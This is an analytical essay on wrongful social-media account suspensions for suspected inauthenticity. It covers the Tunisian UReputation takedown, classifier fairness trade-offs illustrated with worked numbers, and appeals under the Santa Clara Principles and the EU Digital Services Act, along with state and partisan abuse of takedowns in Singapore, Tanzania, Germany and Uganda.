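On May 29 and 30, 2020, Tunisian journalists, bloggers, artists and business owners found that Facebook had deactivated their accounts. Meshkal's *Facebook Deactivates Accounts of Bloggers, Journalists, Artists* identifies several of them, including Haythem El Mekki, who hosted a popular radio programme on current affairs, and Sarah Ben Hamadi, a blogger who used Facebook only with friends and posted about politics elsewhere. Both received a message that the decision was final and that Facebook could not explain it "for security reasons".

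On June 4 Facebook told Meshkal that a "technical error" had removed a small number of profiles, which it had since restored. The next day it announced that it had removed 182 Facebook accounts, 446 pages and 209 Instagram accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It linked the network to UReputation, a Tunisian public relations firm. The same day, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of an American think tank, published its own investigation of the firm, which described an attempt to influence Tunisia's 2019 presidential election and elections elsewhere in Africa.

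Facebook did not explain how the mistaken removals were related to the deliberate ones. Andy Carvin, the lead author of the lab's report, was "almost certain it was an accident", because the innocent accounts were removed at the same moment as the network but did not appear in the data on the network. El Mekki believed that Facebook had treated anyone connected with the firm's staff as part of the firm, including their friends and people who ran a page with them. That claim is based partly on an unnamed source, and Facebook has not confirmed it.

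If El Mekki was right, the method would have caught innocent people. Fifty employees with 500 Facebook friends each could connect the firm to as many as 25,000 people, nearly all of whom would have had no part in its work. Musicians and club promoters would be especially at risk, since they need to know many people and often run pages together. Hamdi Toukebri, a DJ who lost a personal account and a page with 14,000 followers, told Meshkal that friends of friends had apparently worked for UReputation.

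IWatch, a Tunisian anti-corruption group, sent Facebook 56 requests to restore accounts, and Facebook restored 22. IWatch later discovered that another 13 requests came from people who had worked for UReputation, and said that Facebook had restored none of those accounts. The remaining 21 people had neither recovered their accounts nor, as far as IWatch reported, worked for the firm. Even the 13 may have included employees who knew nothing about the fake accounts.

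The consequences were worst for people who depended on Facebook for work. ARTICLE 19's *Tunisia* collected statements from DJs, record labels and a web radio station that had broadcast since 2012. Several of them were trying to restart after the Covid lockdown. Recovering an account often depended on whom the owner knew. A French journalist got an account back within minutes of a newspaper calling Facebook's Paris office, while Toukebri was still waiting when Meshkal published its report.

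Mistaken accusations can also reach the police. In an essay for the Mozilla Foundation, Leil Zahra notes that Facebook said it had shared its findings with law enforcement, and asks what it had told them about the people it removed by mistake.

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now says that the company may remove the accounts of the people responsible for a network but leave up the accounts of uninvolved people, and the communities, that those responsible had targeted or co-opted. This would protect people like those in Tunisia only if Meta checked each person's part in the network before removing accounts.

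### Neutral rules and unequal suspensions

A higher suspension rate for one group does not by itself show that a platform makes more mistakes about that group. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study published in *Nature* of 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election. Half had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second.

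The researchers also examined which news sites these people had linked to before the election. Users of the Trump hashtag had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites, whether professional fact-checkers or a politically balanced panel of ordinary people rated the sites. Twitter would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters under a rule against sharing such links, even if it had applied the rule without regard to politics.

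A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used ratings from X's own users. It found that Community Notes, where users add corrections to posts, flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

Neither study concerned fake accounts specifically. The *Nature* study does not rule out bias, since a platform could be prejudiced against a group whose members also break its rules more often. To test for bias in mistakes, researchers would need to know how many of the suspended people had done nothing wrong, and then compare each side's false positive rate.

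A classifier can flag a larger share of one party's accounts without being more likely to flag its genuine supporters, because operators of fake accounts may target one side of politics more than the other. Suppose that 20% of the accounts that support one party are fake, and 5% of those that support its rival. A classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 19% of the first party's accounts and 5% of the second's. A genuine supporter of either party would still face the same 1% risk of being flagged.

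### Why two measures of fairness conflict

One reasonable definition of fairness is that genuine users in every group face the same risk of being wrongly flagged. Ng and colleagues suggest testing bot detectors for "equalised odds", which requires every group to have the same detection rate and the same false positive rate. Another reasonable definition is equal precision, which requires the same proportion of flagged accounts to be fake in every group. An imperfect detector can't satisfy both equalised odds and equal precision when fakes are more common in one group than in another.

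In the table, two language communities have 100,000 accounts each. In both communities, the classifier catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the people.

| | Community with 5% fakes | Community with 1% fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 4,500 of 5,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| People flagged | 950 of 95,000 | 990 of 99,000 |
| Precision | 83% | 48% |

Genuine users are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in both communities, but most flags in the second are wrong because it has fewer fake accounts.

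A flag multiplies the odds that an account is fake by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 90 here. The odds rise from 5:95 to about 4.7:1 in the first community and from 1:99 to about 0.9:1 in the second. Because the starting odds differ, the platform must use different error rates for the two communities to make the odds after a flag equal.

It could do so by setting a higher threshold in the second community. Suppose this lowers the detection rate there to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.125%. The classifier would then flag 600 fakes and about 124 genuine users, and precision would be 83% in both communities. But a genuine user in the first community would be eight times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second. The second community would also have 400 undetected fakes instead of 100.

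The false positive rate matters most to ordinary users who are not under suspicion, because it is their risk of losing an account. Once the platform has flagged someone, precision matters more, because it affects how seriously a reviewer should take the flag. If a platform automatically suspended flagged accounts in both communities, most of those it suspended in the second would belong to real people.

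### Fakes that pose as members of a community

A real person's account can appear more likely to be fake because the number of fakes in their community has grown, even if the person has done nothing different. Suppose that 10,000 people and 100 fake accounts post in a minority language, and that one of the people has a pattern of activity that is ten times as common among fakes as among people. Based on this pattern alone, the probability that the account is fake is about 9%. If an operator then creates another 900 accounts that pose as speakers of the language, the probability rises to 50%.

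If the platform removes accounts at that level, the person loses theirs because of what a stranger did. The nurse whose internet provider was popular with fake accounts is in the same situation, but a provider is easier to change than a language or religion. Operators often pose as members of a particular community, as the people behind Resisters posed as feminists. An operator could also create such fakes to silence a community.

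Even if a platform chooses not to consider community membership, its classifier might still learn to infer it from the hashtags people use or the accounts they follow.

Real people who resemble the operator are also at risk. Some programs look for sockpuppets by comparing the writing styles of accounts. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested such a program on Reddit comments from people who had stated their gender, age or native language. When the true author was among the suspects, the program's error rates were similar across groups. The researchers then removed the true author, so the program could only pick an innocent person. It tended to pick someone of the same gender, generation or language background as the true author, though not in every test.

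The second test is more realistic in one way, because a platform rarely knows that the guilty person is among its suspects. But it is harsher than actual use has to be, because a platform could let its program name no one. If the program must always name someone, most of the false accusations will fall on the people who write most like the culprit.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A platform could respond to these differences by using a different threshold for each group. The case for this is simplest when a detector works less well for some people. If a score of 0.9 nearly always indicates a fake account among English speakers but often indicates a user of a prayer app among Arabic speakers, the score is weaker evidence that an Arabic speaker's account is fake. A higher threshold for Arabic speakers would then require equally strong evidence to remove an account in either group.

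Separate thresholds are harder to justify when the detector works equally well for both groups but one contains more fakes. The formula for weighing the two errors would give that group a lower threshold, because an account with a given score is more likely to be fake there. This might reduce the total harm, but more of the group's genuine members would be removed because of the fakes around them. It would also help an operator who had created the fakes to get those members removed.

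There are also practical objections to setting different thresholds for different groups. A platform can usually see which language someone writes in, but it would have to ask about or infer their religion or ethnicity. If a government obtained a record of this information, it could endanger the people the record was supposed to protect. People running fake accounts could also pretend to belong to whichever group had the highest threshold. More fake accounts would survive in that group, and its members would suffer more fraud and harassment.

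One compromise is to set a maximum false positive rate for every group and raise the threshold for any group that exceeds it, but never lower a group's threshold because it contains many fakes. This follows from the idea that each genuine user has a right not to face more than a certain risk of wrongful removal. Precision would still differ between groups, so the platform would also need to review flags more carefully in communities with few fakes.

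The compromise depends on measuring the false positive rate in each group, which is difficult for small groups. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a platform would need to test about 3,000 accounts it knew to be genuine and find that the classifier flagged none of them. It might not have that many for people with traditional Lakota names or speakers of a small language. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) recommends tracking false positives by group where the information exists, and using a classifier's results to inform human review instead of acting on them automatically. For a group too small to test, the platform would have to rely mainly on that review, and the reviewer would need to know the language or the naming customs.

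## Whether a wrongful removal can be undone

When a reviewer misjudges an account, or software suspends it without review, the owner has to appeal. How well appeals work affects how readily a platform should suspend accounts.

Suppose that permanently removing a genuine user does 20 times as much harm as leaving one fake account up, and that each day of a temporary suspension does a tenth as much. If a platform restores 99% of the people it wrongly suspends within a day and never restores the rest, the average mistake does about 0.3 times as much harm as a missed fake. By the formula for weighing the two errors, the platform can then suspend any account that is more than 23% likely to be fake. If it restores only 10% of these people, and takes 60 days to do it, the average mistake does 18.6 times as much harm as a missed fake, and the required probability rises to 95%. Suspending accounts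 as a precaution is therefore much easier to defend if the platform quickly restores most of the people it wrongly suspends.

### What a fair process would need

A coalition of human rights groups, advocates and academics issued the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 and later expanded them. Twelve companies, including Meta and Twitter, have endorsed them. EFF helped write the principles and took its standard of "sufficiently high confidence" in automated suspensions from them.

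Under the principles, a platform should tell a suspended user which rule they broke and how it detected the violation, in a notice they can still read after losing the account. The user should be able to add information before the case goes to a reviewer who took no part in the original decision and knows the relevant language and culture. The reviewer should give reasons for the result. Platforms should also consider faster appeals for people who may be the target of an abusive takedown scheme, and for urgent material such as political posts during an election.

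The principles are voluntary, but the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes some of the same protections compulsory:

- Article 17 requires a platform to give reasons when it suspends an account, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automation.
- Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge.
- Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

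The Act lets software suspend an account without human involvement, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on the user's complaint. Under Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform may not take these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The wording does not specify how much the staff must do. Someone who reads the user's explanation and examines the account clearly meets the requirement, but a company might argue that someone who approves hundreds of software recommendations an hour does too.

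Neither the principles nor these three articles require a platform to keep a suspended user's photographs and messages until the appeal is over. If a platform deleted them after a month and the user won the appeal in the fifth month, the platform could restore only an empty account.

### Appeals at Meta

In July 2026 the New York Times reported on several people who had lost Meta accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta replied that it would permanently delete all their information and that they could not request another review.

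The newspaper asked Meta about five accounts. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese report on the investigation, Meta concluded that it had banned two of them by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for good reason. Hackers had taken over the other two and used them to break Meta's child safety rules. Meta considered those bans correct but restored the accounts to their owners. One of these belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Its head, Athenia Rodney, had already sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US consumer protection regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success.

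None of these accounts is known to have been banned for being fake. The Hansons' case came closest, because it involved an accusation of deception, but Meta's fraud rules also cover real people who cheat their customers. Rodney's ban concerned child safety. Roberto Suarez, an influencer with more than 500,000 followers, recovered an account, but Meta suspended it again within weeks over copyright, then restored it after the newspaper asked about it. These cases are evidence about Meta's appeals, but not about how well it recognises fake accounts.

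Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that older tools had made all five bans. He said the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations. Mistakes by the old tools are not evidence against the new ones, but the 13% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the staff were wrong. If staff were wrong in 10% of cases, the new tools would be wrong in 8.7%. The total number of mistakes could still rise if automation led Meta to make more decisions. At those rates, a million decisions by staff would include 100,000 mistakes, and 1.2 million by the new tools would include 104,400. The figure also does not show how often an appeal corrects the mistakes that remain.

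Meta announced in March that AI would handle more decisions on bans and appeals, and months later it laid off thousands of employees, including some who did that work. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals. The group behind it offers account recovery services, so it has an interest in the issue.

Publicity often gets an account restored after an appeal has failed. In one year, more than 500 people complained to the BBC about bans on Facebook and Instagram, according to BBC reporting carried by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. Meta frequently reversed a ban when the BBC raised it, which suggests Meta could have corrected many of these mistakes earlier if someone had reviewed them properly.

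Making recovery easier also has risks, because a platform that restores access without checking who is asking may give a genuine user's account to a thief. In May, hackers exploited Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

### The Oversight Board and the European Commission

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) was its first decision on a permanent ban. Meta had banned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban because the images were threats of serious violence, and the case did not involve fake accounts.

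The Board received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the ban was wrong. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, and others that they could not download their own content. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta's verification service and its promised access to support staff, but still got no useful help. These commenters chose to write in, so their number does not show how common such problems are.

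The case was a pilot, so the Board set out principles for the industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta. It said companies should let users explain themselves in writing when they appeal and should prioritize human review of borderline cases. It considers an appeal ineffective if the company runs the same information through "the same automated process" and expects a different result. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, welcomed the decision and wants Meta to allow appeals for every kind of violation.

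Under its current rules, the Oversight Board can't hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts, so it depends on Meta to refer cases. On December 2 the Board announced another such case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta had banned an Instagram account that had a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. The owner never appealed. Neither this case nor the earlier one tests how Meta treats someone it wrongly suspects of running a fake account.

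The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process did not let users explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made binding Meta's promise to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Meta has four months to make these changes.

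This could help someone like Rodney, who could show warnings of suspicious logins. But Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, questions whether a text box and attachments will be enough. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship in Europe this year, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work it will automate. She also wants the Commission to press Meta to set clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The Commission has no open proceedings on how Meta handles complaints.

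### Independent review in Europe

European users whose appeal the platform rejects can go to one of eleven certified dispute bodies. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, explain that all are currently free to users and that the platform pays whichever side wins. They argue that this encourages the bodies to handle many cases instead of handling them well.

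Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) contains the most useful figures on suspensions. The Centre, one of the eleven bodies, began accepting disputes over suspensions in June 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had received more than 14,000, of which more than 5,000 fell within its remit. It could examine the relevant content in fewer than 150 of those, or under 3%, because platforms did not supply it in the rest. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it examined.

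If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. A default decision does not establish that the suspension was wrong, and the platform can ignore it. Across all types of dispute, 7,378 of the Centre's roughly 10,300 decisions were defaults. Counting these as findings of error would put users' success rate at 88%. Users won 59% of the cases the Centre reviewed, and 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. Even the 35% may be unrepresentative, since platforms might find it easier to supply material for the bans they can best defend.

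The process also suits disputes over offending posts better than disputes over fake accounts. The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but a platform may suspect an account is fake because of shared devices or how it was created, so there may be no offending post to send. Most of the eligible suspensions were for violating "account policies", but the Centre doesn't break this category down, so the number that concerned authenticity is unknown. It does not accept disputes about impersonation or hacked accounts.

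A newer report, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), covers the year to September 2026. The Centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the platform decisions it could review. The 74% includes complaints about harmful posts that platforms had left up, so it is not an error rate for suspensions. Meta has begun to supply somewhat more material about suspended accounts, but users of all platforms often still can't get a meaningful result. The Centre doesn't know how many of its decisions the platforms carry out.

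The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in November, found that the system works but is still developing. It also found weaknesses, including in how platforms share information and whether they implement decisions.

### Why successful appeals are a poor measure of error

Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. The share of all moderation decisions that were wrong may differ from 30%, because most people never appeal and those who do may have better cases. The reversal figure covers every kind of moderation, including the removal of single posts.

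For suspensions, the success rate of appeals also depends on how many operators of fake accounts appeal. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which a platform suspends 100,000 accounts, 10,000 of them genuine. A fifth of the genuine users appeal, and half of those succeed. Here the platform also mistakenly restores 5% of the fake accounts whose operators appeal.

| | Few operators appeal | Many operators appeal |
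|---|---|---|
| Appeals from genuine users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals for fake accounts | 1,800 | 45,000 |
| Genuine accounts restored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fake accounts restored | 90 | 2,250 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 29% | 7% |

The platform wrongly suspends the same 10,000 people whether or not the operators of fake accounts automate their appeals, and 9,000 of those people never get their accounts back. If the operators do automate them, the success rate of appeals falls from 29% to 7%, which makes the platform look more accurate. Most of the accounts it then restores are fake, so a successful appeal does not prove that the suspension was a mistake.

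A low success rate for appeals can also mean that the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose a classifier wrongly suspends 1% of 10 million genuine users, or 100,000 people, and all of them appeal. If a reviewer also misjudges 1% of genuine users, but for unrelated reasons, 1,000 people stay suspended. If the platform instead reviews the appeals by running the same classifier on the same data, all 100,000 stay suspended, and the platform could cite the lack of successful appeals as evidence that its suspensions were correct.

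A human reviewer who sees the classifier's score during an appeal may defer to it. The appeal is more likely to correct a mistake if the reviewer sees information the classifier didn't have, such as the user's explanation.

The Santa Clara Principles ask companies to publish the number of accounts they restore without an appeal, as well as the results of appeals. That number would reveal some mistakes that appeals miss, such as those a company finds after a software fault.

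### When a reversal comes too late

Companies can repair some mistakes in bulk, as X says it did after its spam filter failed in March 2026. When one faulty rule causes thousands of suspensions, a company can find all the affected accounts and restore them together.

A platform can reverse wrongful removals together only if someone notices the fault that caused them. Washenko (2026), in *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May*, reported in July that a fault at Discord, a chat platform, might have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans. Scattered mistakes are harder to undo, because no single fault connects them and each person has to prove their own case.

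Cases at Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026, though the Centre has since cut that average by two weeks. A candidate's volunteer who lost an account a month before an election would probably get a decision after the vote, even if they appealed to the Centre immediately.

A platform's own figures can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 1,000 campaigners, spread evenly over the 30 days before an election, and restores each account after ten days. The platform can truthfully report that it corrected all of its mistakes, even though about 333 campaigners, those suspended in the last ten days, got their accounts back only after people had voted.

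An opponent can exploit the delay by filing false reports in the last week of a campaign, when the victim can't win an appeal in time. The faster appeals that the Santa Clara Principles suggest would make this tactic less useful. But operators of fake accounts would also claim that their cases were urgent, so a platform would need enough reviewers to handle their appeals too. Raising the threshold for removal as the election approaches would protect campaigners without extra staff, but it would leave more fake accounts active when they might do the most harm.

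Restoring an account may not undo the damage even when no deadline is involved. Suarez recovered photographs, followers and messages, so Meta had kept them. But while JuneteenthNY was banned, sponsors who looked it up found an account with only 500 followers, and Rodney had to convince them that it was a real, 17-year-old organisation. Restoring its account did not recover the time spent persuading them or any support it had lost.

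An accusation can also do harm after the suspension ends. A person whom Meta wrongly bans for child exploitation may fear a police investigation or lose the trust of friends. A wrongful ban for running a fake account usually carries less stigma, but it could ruin a journalist, whose work depends on being believed. To repair this harm, a platform would need to state clearly that the accusation was false and tell anyone it had passed the accusation to, including the police.

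### Explaining a suspension without helping evasion

A person can't answer an accusation they don't understand, but a detailed explanation may help the operators of fake accounts. If a platform reveals that it suspended an account for posting exactly once a minute, an operator can make the intervals irregular. Fernández, of X, gave MPs this reason for not describing the signals the company uses to detect fake accounts.

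The Santa Clara Principles let a company make exceptions to the duty to notify users, for example for spam, phishing and malware, if it publishes those exceptions. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act does not require a company to give reasons when it acts against "deceptive high-volume commercial content", and the Act's preamble mentions bots and fake accounts as ways of spreading such content.

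These exceptions depend on what a wrongly suspended person disputes. A shopkeeper whom the software has mistaken for a spammer has a right to reasons under Article 17, but the platform will withhold them because it believes the shopkeeper is a spammer, and spammers have no such right. The Act's exception covers only commercial content, so the operator of a fake political network might receive reasons when the shopkeeper does not.

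A platform could reduce the problem by explaining the accusation without revealing how it detected the account. It could tell one user that it believes a program writes their posts, and another that it believes they run several accounts. The first could reply that they use a scheduling app, and the second that their family shares a phone. Someone running inauthentic accounts would learn little from this, because they already know what they are doing. Some users could avoid suspension if the platform first gave them a challenge to pass.

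Keeping signals secret also hinders large operators less than it hinders honest users. Someone with 1,000 fake accounts can try ten posting patterns on 100 accounts each and see which patterns avoid removal. A person with one account can't experiment, and may never discover that a forgotten app caused the removal.

Some evidence does need stronger protection because operators could not discover it by experiment. For example, investigators might connect a network to its operator because someone once logged in from the wrong office. A platform could show such evidence in confidence to an independent reviewer, who would tell the user only the result. Users would have to trust the reviewer, since they could not challenge evidence they had not seen. But independent reviewers currently see little. When Appeals Centre Europe asks why a platform suspended an account, it sometimes receives only the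 text of the user's profile.

The need for secrecy can also end. Facebook told the Tunisian radio host Haythem El Mekki that it could not explain his removal "for security reasons". If it suspected him of working with UReputation, as he believed, telling him so might have alerted the firm while the investigation was still secret. After Facebook publicly named the firm, the same explanation would have revealed nothing new to the firm's staff, and people still waiting for their accounts could have used it to show they had never worked there.

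## Who controls the threshold and how it can serve censorship

When outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a platform's decisions, whoever influences those decisions has power over who can speak. That power can be used in ways that a more accurate classifier would not prevent. A government can order a company to block accounts. Partisans can file false complaints until the company suspends their opponents. The company itself can extend a rule against fake accounts to real people whose activity it considers harmful.

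### Singapore's orders to block accounts

Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act lets the home affairs minister order platforms to block accounts. The minister first used this power in July 2024, as announced in *Issuance of Account Restriction Directions Under the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021* (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, 2024). That spring, as the country changed prime ministers, 92 accounts on five platforms published more than 120 posts with videos about the succession. The posts alleged that a foreign power controlled Singapore and had helped choose the new leader. The ministry linked the accounts to Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman in exile. It ordered X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok to block them in Singapore, along with three accounts of a local branch of one of Guo's organisations.

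The ministry had some evidence of a campaign. The accounts had posted in a coordinated way at a sensitive time, and Graphika had reported in 2021 that Guo was at the centre of a large disinformation network. But the ministry acted because Guo's network "can and may potentially harness" the accounts for future hostile campaigns, and it did not accuse anyone of using a false identity. The three branch accounts were not among the 92 that had published the posts.

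Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary, lists three conditions for an order under the Act. The minister must suspect, or have reason to believe, that someone is preparing or planning online communications for a foreign principal. The minister must also have reason to believe that the material is likely to appear in Singapore, and must consider the order in the public interest, which includes preventing a loss of public confidence. This comes close to the strong version of the precautionary principle, because suspicion of a plan is enough. The Act also lets a member of the government decide whether people may read a claim that undermines confidence in that government.

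Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of Singapore* (2025) criticises the Act as vague and overbroad, and notes that courts can review only whether the minister followed the correct procedure. According to Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, the government argues that a court hearing might reveal the sensitive information it is trying to protect. A special tribunal hears appeals instead. A tribunal that can examine secret evidence could be a better check than a court that can't, but only if its members are independent enough to overrule a minister.

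Singapore has used the power sparingly. *FICA HIC Directions Issued*, the Ministry of Home Affairs' official list, still contained only the 2024 order in January 2026. In April the government blocked six foreign-run websites made to look Singaporean, according to *Six inauthentic websites blocked* (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). This time it identified a deception, but it again cited what the operators might do later.

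A government can use other laws to have accounts disabled without alleging that they are inauthentic. The Star's *Singapore police order TikTok, Facebook to disable ex-ISA detainee's accounts* (2025) reports that police used the Online Criminal Harms Act against Zulfikar, a man once detained under the country's internal security law. They objected to his posts about relations between Malays and Chinese, and nobody disputed that he had written them. A narrow definition of an inauthentic account therefore protects critics only from orders that allege inauthenticity.

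### False copyright complaints in Tanzania

People outside a company can also get an account suspended by abusing its complaints system. *The New Copyright Trolls* (Grossman, Giles and colleagues at Stanford, 2021) describes how a network that supported Tanzania's government did this to activists on Twitter.

The operators copied text or pictures from tweets by activists critical of the ruling party, posted them on a WordPress site, and backdated the posts so they seemed older than the tweets. Fake accounts posing as Tanzanians or South Africans then complained to Twitter that the activists had stolen the material. Twitter suspended at least two of the activists' accounts and later restored them.

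Techdirt (2021) quotes the digital rights group Access Now, which heard of hundreds of such complaints through its helpline before Tanzania's 2020 election. The BBC's *Tanzania 'using Twitter's copyright policy to silence activists'* features a user known as Kigogo, who shared political gossip with nearly 400,000 followers. In December 2021, more than a year after Access Now first noticed the complaints, Twitter announced that it had suspended 268 accounts in the network. Many of the accounts with African personas had previously used Russian ones, so the operators may have hired help from a Russian-speaking country. None of this establishes that the government itself ran the network.

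The fraud worked because copyright law gives platforms little reason to doubt a complaint. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act shields a platform from lawsuits over its users' posts if it promptly removes material after a valid complaint and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. A platform risks a lawsuit if it leaves the material up, but is safe if it removes it, even when the complaint is false. To contest a complaint, the accused user has to supply personal details, which the platform passes to the accuser. Grossman and colleagues found that at least one target relied on anonymity for safety and so could not formally reply without danger.

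Twitter's bot detector and its rule on fake accounts did not cause these suspensions. The rule eventually helped the activists, because it gave Twitter grounds to remove their accusers. But the same tactic can work on any platform that relies on users' reports of fake accounts. In August 2020 Facebook removed a network in Pakistan that had used a browser extension to mass-report critics of Islam and the Pakistani government.

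### The Querdenken removals in Germany

In September 2021 Facebook removed a network run by people associated with Querdenken, a German movement against Covid restrictions. It did so under a new approach to what it called "coordinated social harm". Gleicher explained in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* that the approach applies to networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break Facebook's rules repeatedly. The people in the network had used their real accounts as well as duplicates. Facebook also stopped anyone from sharing links to their websites.

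Facebook had reasons beyond dislike of the movement's opinions. Gleicher wrote that the network had repeatedly posted incitement to violence, hate speech and harmful health misinformation, and that removing individual posts had not stopped it. Press reports had linked the group to physical attacks on journalists, police and medical staff. A group that persistently breaks a rule can do more harm than any one of its posts, so there is a good argument for treating it as a group. Facebook also left other Querdenken content up.

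The rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires Facebook to find deception about who is behind an account, but the new approach required it to judge posts, including whether claims about health were false. The network's main theme was that the government was using the pandemic to take away people's freedoms, which is a conspiracy theory but also a political opinion. Gleicher did not state how many violations each account had committed, so outsiders could not tell whether Facebook had removed anyone mainly for belonging to the group.

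Facebook told the public that most of the people it was acting against were real. A company that stretched the meaning of "inauthentic" to cover the same people would do more damage, because it would falsely accuse them of deception.

Platforms can also define "network" too broadly. In December 2021 Twitter removed what it described as a spam operation supporting Venezuela's government, in which organisers had encouraged real people to take part. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory examined the accounts and thought they might be four or five separate groups, connected only because they mentioned the same public figures or popular hashtags and broke similar rules. If a platform treats such groups as one network, evidence against one group can count against people in the others who have never dealt with it.

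### Uganda's government and the Facebook ban

Removal can also restrain a government. On January 8, 2021, six days before Uganda's presidential election, Facebook removed 220 accounts, 32 pages, 59 groups and 139 Instagram accounts that promoted President Yoweri Museveni. According to DW's *Facebook shuts down Uganda government accounts* (2021), Facebook linked the network to Uganda's information ministry. The operators had used fake and duplicate accounts to make posts look more popular and to comment on the pages of Museveni's main opponent, Robert Kyagulanyi, a singer known as Bobi Wine.

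The case began with an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which had also investigated the firm behind the Tunisian network. According to DFRLab's *Social media disinformation campaign targets Ugandan presidential election* (2021), the lab sent its findings to Facebook and Twitter, which investigated for themselves before acting. The evidence was strong. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to Ugandan government* (2021) reports that five of the removed profiles belonged to staff at a department of the ministry, and the government's media centre confirmed that its employees had lost accounts.

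Even so, Facebook may have removed a genuine critic. One of the pages was in the name of Cecilia Atim Ogwal, an opposition member of parliament. It regularly condemned police brutality and described debates Ogwal had led, and unlike the other pages, it did not campaign for Museveni. DFRLab thought Ogwal probably ran it. Accounts in the pro-government network had liked and shared the page's posts, which may explain why Facebook linked it to the network.

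On January 12 the government blocked social media, and Museveni complained that the companies were not treating the parties "equitably". The block on Facebook lasted more than five years. It was still in force during the January 2026 election, when Human Rights Watch published *Uganda Blanket Internet Shutdown Violates Rights* (2026). In March a minister said the ban would remain until Meta met the government's conditions, according to The Observer (Uganda). *Uganda finally unblocks Facebook after 6 years* (Pulse Uganda, 2026) reports that people could open the site again in June, though the regulator had not confirmed that the ban was over.

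The government is responsible for the ban, but a platform can foresee this kind of retaliation. If it takes that risk into account, it will demand more evidence before acting against a government that can block it than against an opposition party that can't. If it ignores the risk, millions of people may lose access because of a dispute over a few hundred accounts. A platform could ease this dilemma by committing in advance to apply the same standard of evidence to every party, which would at least make it harder for a government to bargain for an exception.

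### When a neutral rule has chosen targets

Museveni's complaint raises the question of whether a platform investigates both sides equally, which matters even if every account Facebook removed was fake. Suppose the government and the opposition each run 50 fake networks. A platform investigates 40 of the government's and 10 of the opposition's, correctly judges them all to be fake and removes them. The government is left with 10 fake networks and the opposition with 40. The platform applied a neutral rule correctly, but its choice of which networks to investigate gave the opposition a large advantage.

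Removing only one side's fake accounts does little wrong to their operators, who have no right to deceive people, but it wrongs voters because it leaves the other side's deception in place. Police would similarly be taking sides if they stopped speeding drivers only when their cars had a certain party's sticker, even though every driver they stopped was speeding.

A platform's choice of targets often depends on who sends it information. Researchers investigate countries whose languages they read, governments report foreign enemies more readily than their own supporters, and journalists look where they have sources. A platform could therefore enforce its rules unevenly without intending to favour anyone. There is no evidence that DFRLab or Facebook ignored a comparable opposition network in Uganda, but a takedown of one side's accounts doesn't rule that out.

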